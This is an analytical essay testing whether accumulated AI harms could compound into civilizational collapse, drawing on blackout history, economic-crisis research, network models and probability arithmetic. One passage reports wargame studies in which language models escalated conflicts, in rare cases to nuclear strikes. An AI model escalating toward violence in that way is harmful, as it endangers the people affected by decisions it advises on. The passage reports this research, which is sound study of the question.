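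Outside help can limit the economic damage from a long blackout. After Hurricane Maria in 2017, some residents of Puerto Rico waited almost a year for electricity, but the island received billions of dollars in federal aid and insurance payments, and its output fell by only about 4 per cent in 2018. Such help would be scarce after a blackout on three continents.

### The policy failures it would take

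The market loop usually ends quickly because prices fall far enough to attract buyers or a central bank steps in. It could last longer if central banks refused to lend, or if they couldn't tell which banks were solvent. In the Great Depression, both loops ran together for years. Between 1929 and 1933, US share prices fell by almost 90 per cent and thousands of banks failed. Unemployment reached about 25 per cent, and output fell by more than a quarter. The Federal Reserve let many of the banks fail, and in 1932 Congress raised taxes. Recovery began after the government changed its policies in 1933.

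The employment loop is the more likely of the two to sustain itself, because AI would not become worse or more expensive when the economy weakened. The loop would continue only if new work stayed scarce, owners left much of their profit unspent, and governments let household incomes fall year after year. During the Depression, reviving demand eventually gave people their jobs back. If AI could do the lost jobs more cheaply than people, reviving demand would not be enough, and governments would have to keep sharing the gains from AI for as long as people could not earn a living.

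A government might well fail to do this, because the people who lost their jobs would have less money and influence than the owners of AI. But those owners would still want working factories, data centres and power stations. Even a self-sustaining employment loop could therefore lead to the concentrated power that Bales fears, with most people poor in an economy that still produces plenty for a few.

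## Do blackouts and crashes lead to disorder, war and permanent collapse?

Suppose attackers did keep the power off for weeks and markets also crashed. In the perfect storm scenario, riots follow (step 3), governments become too busy at home to help one another (step 5), regional conflicts grow into larger wars (step 6), and civilization may lose the ability to recover (step 7). Kasirzadeh gives each of these steps only a sentence or two, although these are the steps that could turn a disaster into an existential catastrophe.

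### How people behave in blackouts

New York's blackout of July 1977 is the best-known case of a power failure leading to widespread disorder. It lasted about 25 hours and affected nine million people. In *Impact Assessment of the 1977 New York City Blackout*, a study for the US Department of Energy, Corwin and Miles (1978) counted 1,809 incidents of looting and vandalism and 2,931 arrests. The city had 1,037 fires, about three times as many as on a normal day. The blackout cost at least $350 million, almost half of it from looting and arson.

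Other blackouts have been much calmer. Corwin and Miles describe looting as negligible when New York lost power in November 1965. During the August 2003 blackout, the city's police made about 850 arrests, fewer than the 950 of an average summer day, and linked only about 250 of them to the outage, according to The New York Sun's *Sea Change*. Police in Cleveland, Detroit and New Jersey also reported ordinary or low levels of crime. *When the Lights Went Out* (Domash, 2004) attributes much of the calm to how quickly departments sent officers into high-crime areas, which they had practised since the attacks of 11 September 2001. There was still some looting in Canada, where The Independent reported 114 incidents in Toronto and 23 in Ottawa.

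Within days of the 2025 Iberian blackout, Spain's state polling institute, CIS, asked people how their neighbours and others they met had behaved. CIS's *88.2% positively valued civic behavior during the blackout* (2025) reports that the great majority answered "good" or "very good", and that 78 per cent said they had not been afraid. Yet almost 60 per cent thought the government had told them too little, and more than a quarter believed someone had caused the blackout deliberately, for example with a cyberattack. Evidently people can still treat one another well, at least for a day, when they suspect an attack and feel let down by their government.

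The disorder of 1977 had particular causes. The power failed during a heat wave, after dark, when most shops had closed, and the city had laid off thousands of police officers in a fiscal crisis two years earlier. *Predictors of Looting in Selected Neighborhoods of New York City* (Genevie, Kaplan and colleagues, 1987) found more looting in neighbourhoods with more unemployment, violent crime and burglary, and where residents thought worse of the police, and less looting where residents supported one another. This is good evidence for Kasirzadeh's idea that joblessness and distrust can build up for years and make a blackout more violent. But a comparison of neighbourhoods can't easily separate the effect of distrust from that of poverty.

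Sociologists who study disasters have long found that panic and looting are rarer than most people think. Survivors usually help one another, forming what researchers call a "therapeutic community". In *Forecasting Crime During Disaster*, Van Brown (2026) argues that crime does break out under some conditions. Van Brown compares the 1977 blackout with Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, and points to unemployment, existing crime and unstable policing, but concedes that some thieves simply take an opportunity.

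Both views can be true if most people help while a minority steal. After Chile's 2010 earthquake, looting in some of the worst-hit towns was so serious that the government sent in the army. Even so, home burglaries in the areas that shook hardest fell by 15 to 30 per cent that year relative to areas the earthquake did not directly affect.

Exaggerated fear of disorder can also do damage. After Hurricane Katrina, journalists repeated false rumours of mass murder among people sheltering in the New Orleans stadium, and the mayor moved 1,500 police officers from search and rescue to stopping looters. A convincing deepfake of a riot might have a similar effect, even if it deceived only a few officials.

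A blackout lasting weeks would be a harder test than any of these. Corwin and Miles note that most New York apartment buildings had roof tanks that held enough water for one or two days. The power returned at about the time many of those tanks would have run dry. Corwin and Miles also expected fuel to become a problem in a longer outage, because most petrol pumps need electricity.

Venezuela's blackout of March 2019 comes closer to the scenario. Much of the country had little or no power for most of a week. The economy had already shrunk by about half, two men claimed to be president, and the government blamed an American cyberattack, though engineers mostly blamed poor maintenance. Looters ransacked about 500 businesses in and around Maracaibo, the second-largest city, and patients died in hospitals that had lost power. But there was much less looting in most cities, and the government survived.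 Step 3 is plausible in a poor and angry city after several days without power. It is much less certain whether many countries would become ungovernable after several weeks, because nearly all the disasters that researchers have studied ended sooner or were relieved by outside help.

### Unrest after economic shocks

Jacopo Ponticelli and Hans-Joachim Voth counted demonstrations, riots, general strikes, assassinations and attempted revolutions in 25 European countries between 1919 and 2008. When governments were increasing spending, the average country had fewer than 1.5 such events a year. It had nearly two when governments cut spending by at least 1 per cent of national output, and more than three when they cut it by at least 5 per cent. Unrest was about twice as common under the deepest cuts as when spending was rising, but most states can handle three such events a year.

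Financial crises also change how people vote. Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch examined more than 800 elections in 20 advanced economies since 1870. After a financial crisis, far-right parties' share of the vote rose by about 30 per cent on average, which would take a party from 10 per cent to 13. Riots doubled, anti-government demonstrations almost tripled, and governments' majorities shrank. Ordinary recessions had no comparable effect.

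The smaller majorities best support Kasirzadeh's argument, because a weak government may struggle to act just when its country needs it to. But most of these effects faded within ten years, so they look more like a decade of political trouble than a self-reinforcing process.

Averages can hide a disastrous case, such as Germany in the early 1930s, when the government cut spending and raised taxes during the Depression. Gregori Galofré-Vilà and colleagues found that the Nazi vote was two to five percentage points higher in districts where austerity was one standard deviation more severe. Hitler's government went on to start a world war, so an economic crisis can contribute to a global catastrophe by changing who governs, even without a general breakdown of order. The United States had a comparably deep depression and remained a democracy, which is a reason not to treat the German outcome as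 normal.

The research supports the direction of step 3, but its effect sizes come from societies in which almost everything still worked. No study covers a shock as large as the loss of electricity across three continents. The doubling of riots after a banking crisis is weak evidence of how much disorder there would be if shops had no food for a month.

### What happened to cooperation during Covid

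Covid-19 is the best recent example of a shock that struck health, trade and politics worldwide at once. Kasirzadeh cites it to show how quickly a crisis can spread, and Bales to show how one can overload institutions. A sceptic can cite it as evidence that societies can survive such a shock. Governments, farms and power grids kept running, even though the World Health Organization estimates that about 14.9 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have in normal years.

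Governments often cooperated badly, as we would expect from step 5. By April 2020, 80 countries and customs territories had restricted exports of goods such as masks and ventilators, according to the World Trade Organization. Rich countries later bought most of the early vaccine supply.

Other kinds of cooperation worked very well. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and companies had effective vaccines before the end of the year. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated that vaccination prevented between 14 and 20 million deaths in its first year. Some laboratories, manufacturers and regulators achieved this without every government agreeing on a plan. Recovery from a blackout might likewise depend more on a few transformer factories and the ships that carry their products than on agreement among governments.

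Sri Lanka shows how far harms can compound in one country. The government cut taxes in 2019, and the pandemic then ended most tourism. A sudden ban on chemical fertilisers damaged harvests in 2021, and fuel prices jumped after Russia invaded Ukraine. In 2022 the country ran out of foreign currency, defaulted on its debts and had power cuts of up to 13 hours a day. Protesters stormed the president's residence, and he fled.

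This was a polycrisis, and it brought down Sri Lanka's government. But parliament chose a successor, India and the International Monetary Fund lent money, and the economy was growing again by late 2023. If its lenders had also been in crisis, Sri Lanka would probably have suffered for much longer.

The pandemic is also an incomplete test, because electricity and communications never failed. Doctors could still consult colleagues abroad, and governments could still send people money. Civilization survived poor cooperation between governments, but that doesn't show it could survive poor cooperation and a long blackout at the same time.

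### From crisis to war

The pandemic contributed to at least one major war. Ethiopia's government postponed the elections due in August 2020, citing Covid, and the region of Tigray held its own vote in defiance. The dispute helped start a civil war that probably killed hundreds of thousands of people. The two sides had been rivals for years, so they might have fought anyway.

Researchers disagree about how often economic trouble leads to civil war. Edward Miguel, Shanker Satyanath and Ernest Sergenti used rainfall to study economic shocks in 41 African countries. They found that when growth was five percentage points lower, the chance of civil conflict rose by about half the following year. Antonio Ciccone later re-examined the rainfall data and argued that it did not support this conclusion.

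Step 6 requires wars to grow beyond single regions, and the usual explanation is that leaders attack other countries to distract people from problems at home. The standard example is Argentina's military rulers, who invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 during an economic crisis and growing protests.

The wider evidence doesn't support this as a general rule. Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans found that leaders in danger of losing office were less likely than others to start international crises. Taylor Fravel found that China had offered compromises in 17 of its 23 territorial disputes since 1949, usually when it faced threats at home such as the revolt in Tibet. A government that needs its soldiers to control its own cities has good reason to avoid a foreign war.

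Retaliation seems a more likely cause of war than the desperation and opportunism that Kasirzadeh mentions. A country that lost power for weeks because of a cyberattack might regard the attack as an act of war and blame the wrong state. In 2018 the United States said it might consider using nuclear weapons after "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", including attacks on infrastructure. FAS warns that AI may leave people less time to respond to a threat, which could also leave them less time to find out who was responsible.

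In survey experiments, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found that Americans were less willing to retaliate with force for a cyberattack than for a conventional attack that did the same damage. But the attacks were hypothetical, and people who had spent three weeks without heating might be more willing to retaliate.

AI might also push governments towards war if officials relied on its advice. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five language models in a simulation. In each game, eight copies of one model ran eight invented countries for 14 turns, choosing from actions that ranged from peace talks to a nuclear strike. Some games began with a cyberattack, some with an invasion and some with no crisis. All five models tended to escalate, often through arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

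Newer models have also escalated. In 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games, although all-out nuclear war was rare. The games began in a nuclear crisis, so the figure doesn't measure how often a model would turn a blackout into a war.

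Neither experiment compared the models with people playing the same game. Max Lamparth and colleagues made that comparison with 214 national security experts and a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on many broad choices but differed significantly on particular actions, and the results varied with the model and its instructions. In 2025, Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter repeated Rivera and colleagues' design with simple changes to how people controlled the models, and escalation fell substantially.

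A military that used an unmodified chatbot as its strategist would be taking a serious risk, but these games don't show that militaries will do so. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement might not hold under pressure, and it still lets officials take an AI system's advice.

If a war turned nuclear, it could do far more damage than the blackout. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that more than five billion people could die after a war between the United States and Russia, mostly of hunger, because soot would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Bales mentions in a footnote that weakened societies might be more vulnerable to nuclear war. He doesn't develop the idea, though this may be the most dangerous path from step 5.

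### Would a collapse last?

To recover, people would only have to preserve or rebuild enough for a viable human future. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that this doesn't have to include today's institutions or technology. Even a world of poor farming states with no internet could recover in this sense if later generations were able to build something much better.

Past recoveries have often been slow. Mainland Greece lost writing after its palace states fell around 1200 BC and took about four centuries to regain it. The city of Rome had perhaps a million inhabitants at its height and did not reach that number again until the twentieth century. Both examples are still evidence against permanent collapse, because even four centuries is a short part of human history. They also suggest that surviving neighbours can help recovery. The Greeks adapted the alphabet of the Phoenicians,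 who had kept theirs, and the eastern half of the Roman Empire lasted almost a thousand years after the western half fell.

Some archaeological evidence suggests that repeated shocks can strengthen a society. Philip Riris and colleagues (2024) used radiocarbon dates to trace population changes in 16 parts of the world over 30,000 years. Populations that had suffered more frequent downturns became better at withstanding and recovering from later ones. This is the opposite of what the accumulative hypothesis predicts for AI harms. But those societies had centuries to change how they farmed and stored food, while the perfect storm scenario unfolds over about 15 years.

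The most direct research on a long loss of electricity concerns food. Jessica Moersdorf and colleagues (2024) estimated how yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat would change if the whole world lost its electrical infrastructure and industry. In the first year, when farmers could ration existing stocks of fuel, fertiliser and pesticide, yields would fall by 15 to 37 per cent, depending on the crop, and once the stocks ran out, they would fall by 35 to 48 per cent. Some regions might lose 75 per cent, while most African countries would lose less because their farmers use fewer industrial products.

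Those losses would be terrible, but the remaining crops could still feed most people. According to a 2013 estimate by Emily Cassidy and colleagues, people directly eat only about 55 per cent of the calories in the world's crops. Most of the rest goes to animals or becomes fuel. If every harvest fell by 48 per cent, the remaining 52 per cent would almost equal what people now eat directly. Moving the food to people would be harder. A city of ten million people can starve while grain rots a few hundred kilometres away, if lorries have no fuel and nobody can pay the farmers. Failed water and sewage systems would also spread disease, so deaths could reach hundreds of millions or more.

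William Graham, who chaired a US commission on electromagnetic attack, gave a much bleaker estimate. In 2008 he told Congress that without its infrastructure the United States might support only about 30 million people, a tenth of its population. He based this on how many people had lived there when the economy was mostly rural, and he had no detailed model of what would happen. Even at that level, there would be about as many Americans as in 1860, with far more scientific knowledge than anyone had then.

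The best argument that modern societies would find recovery harder is that people have forgotten how to live without their technology. In 2019, Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse, compared civilization to a badly built ladder whose rungs fall away as people climb. Someone who slips near the bottom can start again, but a fall from high up may be fatal. Few office workers could grow their own food, and a computer chip factory depends on thousands of suppliers. AI could make recovery even harder, because people who let it do their engineering or medicine may stop learning to do that work themselves.

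But people in many places still have the older skills. About a quarter of the world's workers farm, many of them with little machinery. Survivors would also have books, tools and huge amounts of refined metal, none of which earlier societies had when they began. They would know that germs cause disease and that a moving magnet can generate electricity, which took humanity thousands of years to discover. A society might need several generations to make computer chips again, but it could have clean water and simple electric motors long before that.

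Fuel might be a more lasting obstacle. Industrial societies have already burned much of the coal and oil that people could reach with simple tools. Lewis Dartnell, who has written about how survivors might rebuild, thought in 2015 that an industrial revolution might be possible with charcoal, water power and wind instead, although much harder. Brazil's iron industry already uses charcoal on a large scale. Slower growth would not make a collapse permanent, but over centuries at a low level of development, there would be more time for another disaster to destroy the society.

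Kasirzadeh's reply about Covid concerns how far a collapse could spread and does not show that it would last. Trade and communications can carry a crisis between countries only while they work. Once they fail, each region's recovery depends much more on its own farms, fuel and government. Because these differ between regions, it is unlikely that every region would fail permanently.

For the collapse to last, something would have to keep preventing recovery in every region long after the original attack. A ruined climate or weapons that kept destroying whatever people rebuilt might do this. Malicious software that survived in the world's computers could make the old networks unusable, but it could not stop people from building water mills or generators that work without computers.

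## Which interactions carry the causal weight?

Most of the links in the perfect storm scenario look fairly weak individually, but its defenders can reply that a badly weakened society would face all of them together. Simple arithmetic shows when this reply works. The probabilities and loop strengths here are invented for illustration, since nobody has measured the real ones.

### Shared weakness

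Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that AI harms leave the world badly weakened by 2040. If they do, each of the seven steps in the crisis sequence has a 70 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones have. If they don't, each step has only a 10 per cent chance. The probability of the whole sequence is then

0.2 × 0.7⁷ + 0.8 × 0.1⁷ ≈ 0.0165

or about 1 in 60. Almost all of this comes from the weakened world.

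An analyst who overlooks the shared cause and treats the seven steps as independent would multiply their average chances of 22 per cent together and get about 1 in 40,000, which is some 660 times too low. Each step that happens is evidence that the world is badly weakened, and the next step is more likely in a weakened world. The chance that the world is badly weakened is 20 per cent before the crisis, 64 per cent after step 1 and 92 per cent after step 2.

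The compounding view is therefore largely a claim that the harms depend on a shared weakness. A sceptic who dismisses the scenario by multiplying seven small probabilities treats the harms as independent, and so assumes the disputed point that no such weakness exists.

But the weakness probably has little effect on some of the steps. For example, engineers can restart an undamaged grid whether or not the public trusts the government. If the weakness affected only steps 3, 4 and 5, and the other four steps each had an independent 22 per cent chance, the chance of all seven steps happening would be about 0.00016, only six or seven times the analyst's figure.

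The weakness also has to affect many countries at once. Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios tend to assume AI will spread in much the same way everywhere, although the United States, the European Union and China have very different institutions. For instance, the EU's stronger protections for workers might help it absorb job losses. If three continents each had an independent 20 per cent chance of being badly weakened, there would be a 0.8 per cent chance of all three being badly weakened. Shared markets and AI models would raise that figure, but probably not to 20 per cent.

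### Loops

The earlier examples of feedback loops follow a simple formula. If each pass around a loop returns a fraction *g* of the disturbance, the total effect is the first shock multiplied by

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g)

as long as *g* is below 1. That gives the earlier totals of two for *g* = 0.5 and ten for *g* = 0.9.

Weakening a loop therefore helps most when the loop is strong. Cutting *g* by 0.1 halves the total if *g* starts at 0.9, but reduces it by only a sixth if *g* starts at 0.5.

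In Bales's four-link example, disinformation makes society work less well, which raises unemployment, which alienates people, which makes them more susceptible to disinformation. We find *g* by multiplying the strengths of the links. Even if every link passed on 80 per cent of the disturbance, *g* would be only 0.41, and the loop would add about 70 per cent to the original harm. If one link passed on just 10 per cent and the others still passed on 80, the loop would add about 5 per cent. Some links might amplify what they receive, but we would need more evidence for that than a plausible story about each link.

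Feedback loops can do much more damage together than separately. Suppose two loops both run through public trust, and each turns 45% of any loss of trust into further loss. Either loop alone would multiply an initial loss by about 1.8. Together they would feed back 90% and multiply it by ten. This may be the clearest mathematical case for compounding, since someone who studied either loop alone would find nothing alarming.

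Counteracting loops, such as protests, courts or new regulations, reduce the amplification. If they lowered *g* from 0.9 to 0.5, the shock would double instead of growing tenfold. Jedlička's complaint that the scenarios include only reinforcing feedback is serious because leaving out one moderate counteracting loop can make the predicted damage five times too large.

Harm can also build up without interaction. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* lists repetition, ordering and persistence alongside feedback as ways risk can develop through everyday use of AI. Suppose deepfakes reduce trust in a society by one unit every year, and 90 per cent of the accumulated loss carries over to the next year. The total loss approaches ten units, just as it would with a strong feedback loop. A long decline in trust would therefore not show that AI harms were making one another worse.

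### Networks that depend on each other

Research on networks offers another reason to take shared failure seriously. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) describes two networks, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Each station is paired with one computer, and neither works without the other. To work, each must also be connected to the main body of its own network. When some stations fail, their computers fail too. This cuts other computers off from the main body, which disables more stations, and so on.

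The result depends on how many links each component has. If components have four links on average, a single random network keeps a connected core until about 75 per cent of them have failed at random. Two such networks that depend fully on each other lose their core when only about 39 per cent of the components in one of them fail. They also collapse with less warning, because nearly a third of the components still work together just before a few more failures destroy the core. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review of this research, also contrasts the gradual breakdown of an isolated network with the abrupt collapse of interdependent ones.

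Heavily connected hubs help hold a single network together, but they offer much less protection when two networks depend on each other, because a hub in one may depend on a poorly connected component in the other.

Kasirzadeh cites the published version of this work, from 2010, to show that local failures can overload other components. But components in the model don't carry any load, and they fail because they lose their partners or connections. The model strongly supports another part of her argument, that a system can seem to withstand failures until shortly before it collapses.

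The model's main weakness is the assumption that nothing has a backup. A hospital with its own generator can survive the failure of its power station, and a substation with manual switches can survive the failure of its computer. Roni Parshani, Sergey Buldyrev and Shlomo Havlin showed in 2010 that if few enough components depend on the other network, the collapse becomes gradual again. The thresholds also apply to random failures, and attackers who chose their targets well could do more damage with fewer targets. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), a companion paper, gives an example in which the failure of one power station blacks out more than half of the system.

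More realistic models can reverse the conclusion. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, point out that failures in real power grids don't spread as they do in a simple model of contagion. Their model of a grid was more fragile by itself than the contagion model, but connecting it to a communication network usually made it safer, because operators could see trouble and respond. The connection did harm when losing communications immediately caused grid equipment to fail. Whether a connection helps or harms therefore depends mostly on what a machine does when it loses its instructions, which engineers can choose in advance.

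Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, found that the number of connections matters too. In their model, a component that exceeds its capacity passes its load to its neighbours, which may then become overloaded. They raised the share of components with a link to a second network from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 13. This cut the chance that a cascade would affect more than half of the first network by 70 per cent, because the second network could absorb some of the load.

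Beyond a certain number of connections between the two networks, the danger rose again. Each network received more of the other's overloads, and the extra links increased the total load that could feed a cascade. Connections that protected one network also made larger cascades possible across both, so a grid owner who looks after only one grid may increase the risk for everyone.

None of these models includes voters, banks or governments, so we can't use their thresholds to estimate how much distrust or unemployment a society can bear. They do show that more connections don't always make a system more fragile. Much depends on whether a connection lets one part help another or leaves it unable to function alone.

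### Removing one harm at a time

We can test the scenario more directly by removing each background harm and asking what would still happen.

| Harm removed | What the crisis would lose | What would still follow |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Part of the distrust in step 4 | The blackout, the crash and much of the anger behind the riots |
| Digital insecurity | The cyberattack in step 1 | Nothing, unless another shock took its place |
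| Surveillance | Some distrust, but also a way to control crowds | All seven steps, with riots perhaps more likely |
| Lost trust | Most of step 4 | The blackout, the crash, some riots, and governments busy at home |
| Economic damage | Part of the market's weakness and of the public's anger | The blackout, and a deep slump if it lasted for weeks |
| Lost rights | Very little | All seven steps |

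Digital insecurity is the only indispensable harm, and only because it causes the first shock. Kasirzadeh never mentions surveillance when describing the crisis and mentions rights once, in a list of the things that converge. None of the harms in the table explains why the collapse would be permanent, so removing any of them would leave its permanence just as uncertain.

Removing harms one at a time can make them look less important than they are. Distrust in the scenario comes from deepfakes, surveillance and economic hardship, and any two might keep it high without the third. Each would then seem unnecessary, even though removing all three would make a large difference.

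Adding harms to a healthy society avoids this problem. If only digital security decayed, attackers might cause a blackout, but an otherwise healthy society would probably end it within days. If trust and the economy decayed but the grid stayed safe, the country would be unhappy but still have electricity, as many countries are today. Even a blackout there would be brief if engineers could restart the grid. But if physical damage kept the power off for weeks, the low trust and weak economy would matter a great deal.

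In the perfect storm, the interaction between a long outage and a low capacity to respond therefore matters most. The other interactions, such as unemployment making people more receptive to propaganda, contribute mainly by reducing that capacity in the years before the outage.

The same test is useful for the polycrisis model. Bales considers but doesn't adopt a stricter version of the model, in which the catastrophe would not have happened without the interactions. His ending in which a few people hold nearly all the power might fail this stricter test, because unequal access to AI could concentrate power even without cyberattacks or accidents. The other harms contribute by leaving the public too divided, and institutions too exhausted, to stop it. Response capacity is again the common element, although this scenario doesn't involve a blackout.

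### Bottleneck or shared weakness?

In the invented example, suppose governments reduced the chance of one step in the weakened world from 70 per cent to 1 per cent. Whichever step they chose, the probability of the whole sequence would fall seventyfold, to about 0.00024. Finding a bottleneck is so valuable because they could do this without restoring trust or repairing the economy. To achieve the same reduction by improving response capacity, governments would have to lower the chance of every step from 70 to about 38 per cent.

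That comparison favours protecting the grid, but it assumes there is only one route. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that blocking an essential transition lowers the risk from that route, but other routes may remain, and some can enter the sequence at a later stage. For example, a war can start without a blackout.

Suppose that in the weakened world a pandemic or some other shock has an independent 30 per cent chance of setting off the later steps. Nearly eliminating the blackout would then reduce the total probability by 61 per cent instead of 99 per cent. Lowering the probability of each of the six later steps from 70 to 50 per cent would reduce it by 87 per cent. When even one other shock can set off the later steps, a moderate improvement in response capacity can reduce the risk more than nearly perfect protection against the cyberattack.

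The perfect storm as Kasirzadeh wrote it thus depends on the blackout, but the accumulative hypothesis does not, because it allows for any triggering event. Response capacity matters to the hypothesis as a whole, and it is much harder to improve or measure. A government can test whether a substation can be operated by hand, but it has no comparable test of whether its citizens would cooperate in an emergency none of them has experienced.

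The hypothesis has one true bottleneck, the failure to recover. Seeds, spare parts, printed manuals and regions that can feed themselves would help recovery after a cyberattack, a pandemic or a war, and they are useful even if the compounding view is wrong. They would do nothing against a permanent dictatorship, where the equivalent safeguard is a lasting way to remove the people or AI systems in charge.

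### Interactions that reduce harm

Some interactions between harms would make the outcome less severe:

- **Accidents can lead to better rules.** Bales mentions this only as a possibility for AI, but it has happened with electricity. Two years after the 2003 blackout in North America, the US Congress passed a law that made reliability standards for the grid mandatory.
- **Job losses can create organised opposition.** Jedlička points to the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on the use of AI. He argues that many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may organise more effectively than the workers whom earlier machines displaced.
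- **Distrust can weaken propaganda.** People who doubt everything they see online are harder to deceive, although they are also harder to warn.
- **Surveillance can prevent riots.** The evidence from China suggests that it does, at a great cost to the people under surveillance.
- **A blackout can interrupt other AI harms.** Without electricity, chatbots, cameras and trading programs stop working, and so might some of the computers that the attackers need.

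Opposition to AI might not always reduce harm. Jedlička imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or autonomy because of it. A strike that wins protection for workers weakens a feedback loop, but sabotage of data centres might give a government a reason to expand surveillance. The effect of opposition on a society's stability probably depends on whether its institutions can turn grievances into compromises.

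*Artificial Intelligence in the polycrisis* examines 14 self-reinforcing dynamics behind global crises, including environmental ones, and concludes that AI strengthens these dynamics but could also counteract them. For example, AI may improve efficiency and information gathering, but also intensify arms races and lock societies into harmful infrastructure.

### What experts and models have covered

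The survey by Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to estimate the likelihood of harm from individual risks, so its figures may not show how strongly those risks interact. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's reasons and can then revise their answers over several rounds. Assuming governments and companies took no further precautions, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The highest figures were about 21 per cent, for dangerous AI capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks. The experts gave concentrated power 18 per cent and false information 13 per cent.

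Five risks stayed above 10 per cent even with practical and affordable precautions, including concentrated power, and inequality and unemployment. The experts may have been more worried than most because they volunteered for the study and rated only the risks on which they claimed expertise.

Saeri and colleagues considered the risks separately and did not assess their joint probability, though they say that catastrophes from different risks are probably correlated. They also acknowledge that some risks interact, such as disinformation and the loss of trust in institutions, but their survey put these in separate categories.

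We can therefore learn very little about compounding from the ratings. If each of the 18 risks had a 10 per cent chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85 per cent. If they always occurred together, it would be only 10 per cent, but all 18 catastrophes would happen at once, which is much closer to what proponents of the compounding view fear. A survey would be more useful if it included conditional questions, such as how much more damage a major cyberattack would do in a country where most people had stopped trusting official announcements.

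Other research has a similar gap. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* maps separate pathways for six risks, including cyberattacks and geopolitical conflict. It notes that researchers often neglect second-order effects, such as political instability that follows mass unemployment. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, study interactions between AI agents rather than between social harms. In one of their scenarios, agents that trade electricity on a smart grid follow one another's behaviour and make the market volatile. They say research on such risks is only beginning.

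No one appears to have published the kind of simulation of the accumulative hypothesis that Kasirzadeh calls for. She says researchers would need to check such models against historical data and controlled experiments. The closest models cover only part of the problem. One deals with the loss of a single adaptive capacity, and another with companies that automate more than is good for them. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) models how a technological civilization might collapse and recover, but it includes AI only as safety research, one of several ways to lower a general rate of existential hazards. Resource depletion is the main cause of collapse in all but one of its scenarios. The model doesn't represent trust, unemployment or disinformation as separate causes.

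A simulation could be useful even before anyone knew the true strength of each link. Researchers could vary the links one at a time to see which ones changed the outcome, then try to measure those first. The simulation's forecasts would be much less reliable. A shock would grow about sevenfold if the main loop had a *g* of 0.85 and twentyfold if it had a *g* of 0.95, and no current data on trust, unemployment or unrest could distinguish between those two values.

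## What the scenarios leave unspecified

The scenarios leave out most of the numbers, and some of the events, needed to build the simulation that Kasirzadeh calls for. Many of these omissions are harmless, because an illustration doesn't have to be complete. Others concern steps that she and her critics disagree about, so readers have to fill in those steps themselves before they can judge them.

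### Details an illustration can do without

Kasirzadeh graphs how decisive and accumulative risks escalate, and notes that the time axis is "purely illustrative and not tied to specific units". The missing units matter little because the story itself includes dates.

The scenario's background includes "more infectious and deadly pathogens," but nobody releases one during the crisis. This probably helps the argument, because if a plague killed most people, the scenario would no longer show that lesser harms can end civilization.

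Kasirzadeh gives no source or calculation for the loss of nearly 40 per cent of jobs, or for her statement that the richest 0.1 per cent own more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. In 2024 the International Monetary Fund estimated that almost 40 per cent of jobs worldwide were exposed to AI, but that figure includes jobs in which AI might make workers more productive. If she based her figure on that estimate, she treated exposure as job loss. But the first version of her scenario reached the same crisis without mass unemployment, so the exact figure can't matter much to the ending.

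### Gaps at the disputed steps

The missing threshold is more serious, because the accumulative hypothesis depends on how weak a society can become before a shock brings it down. In a footnote, Kasirzadeh suggests setting the threshold with risk assessments, past trends, expert opinion and regular monitoring, but says that evaluating it is "beyond the scope of this paper". Until someone evaluates it, no event can count against the hypothesis, because a defender can wait to see whether a society survives a shock before saying whether it had reached the threshold.

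Kasirzadeh also doesn't say who is behind the "orchestrated" cyberattack, and a few sentences later refers to "multiple cyberattacks", so there may be several attackers. Without knowing who they are, readers can't judge whether they could and would black out three continents.

In Kasirzadeh's story, nobody successfully defends anything during the crisis. Her graph is more balanced, because its accumulative line zigzags to represent "potential local recoveries", but none of these appears in the story. Sceptics who trust in adaptation think such recoveries would outpace the damage. Bales doesn't fill this gap either, but is open about leaving out defenders and AI's benefits.

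Finally, neither philosopher estimates how much of the harm would happen without AI. Bales raises the question only for accidents, noting that AI makes things worse only if it causes more harm than the systems it replaces. The same point applies to distrust, inequality, surveillance and cyberattacks, which all existed before modern AI.

Murray and colleagues deal with this by first estimating each risk without AI, from historical rates and past cases, and then estimating how much AI adds. Suppose the chance of a worldwide breakdown this century were 2 per cent without AI and 2.5 per cent with it. Even a perfect AI policy would then remove only a fifth of the risk. Murray and colleagues don't claim that their method works for diffuse harms that cascade over time, such as disruption of the labour market. A baseline for the perfect storm would therefore be hard to estimate, but without one,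 nobody can say how much of the danger comes from AI.

### Plausible and probable

Both philosophers can reply that they claim only plausibility. Kasirzadeh leaves the probability of a catastrophe for others to investigate, and Bales says only that a catastrophic polycrisis deserves further study.

This defends the harmless omissions well but the others less well, because a route is only as plausible as its least plausible step, and readers can't judge a step that nobody has described.

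A detailed story can also feel more probable than it is. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, studied the *conjunction fallacy*, the mistake of judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. It has to be a mistake, because whenever both events happen, each of them happens:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

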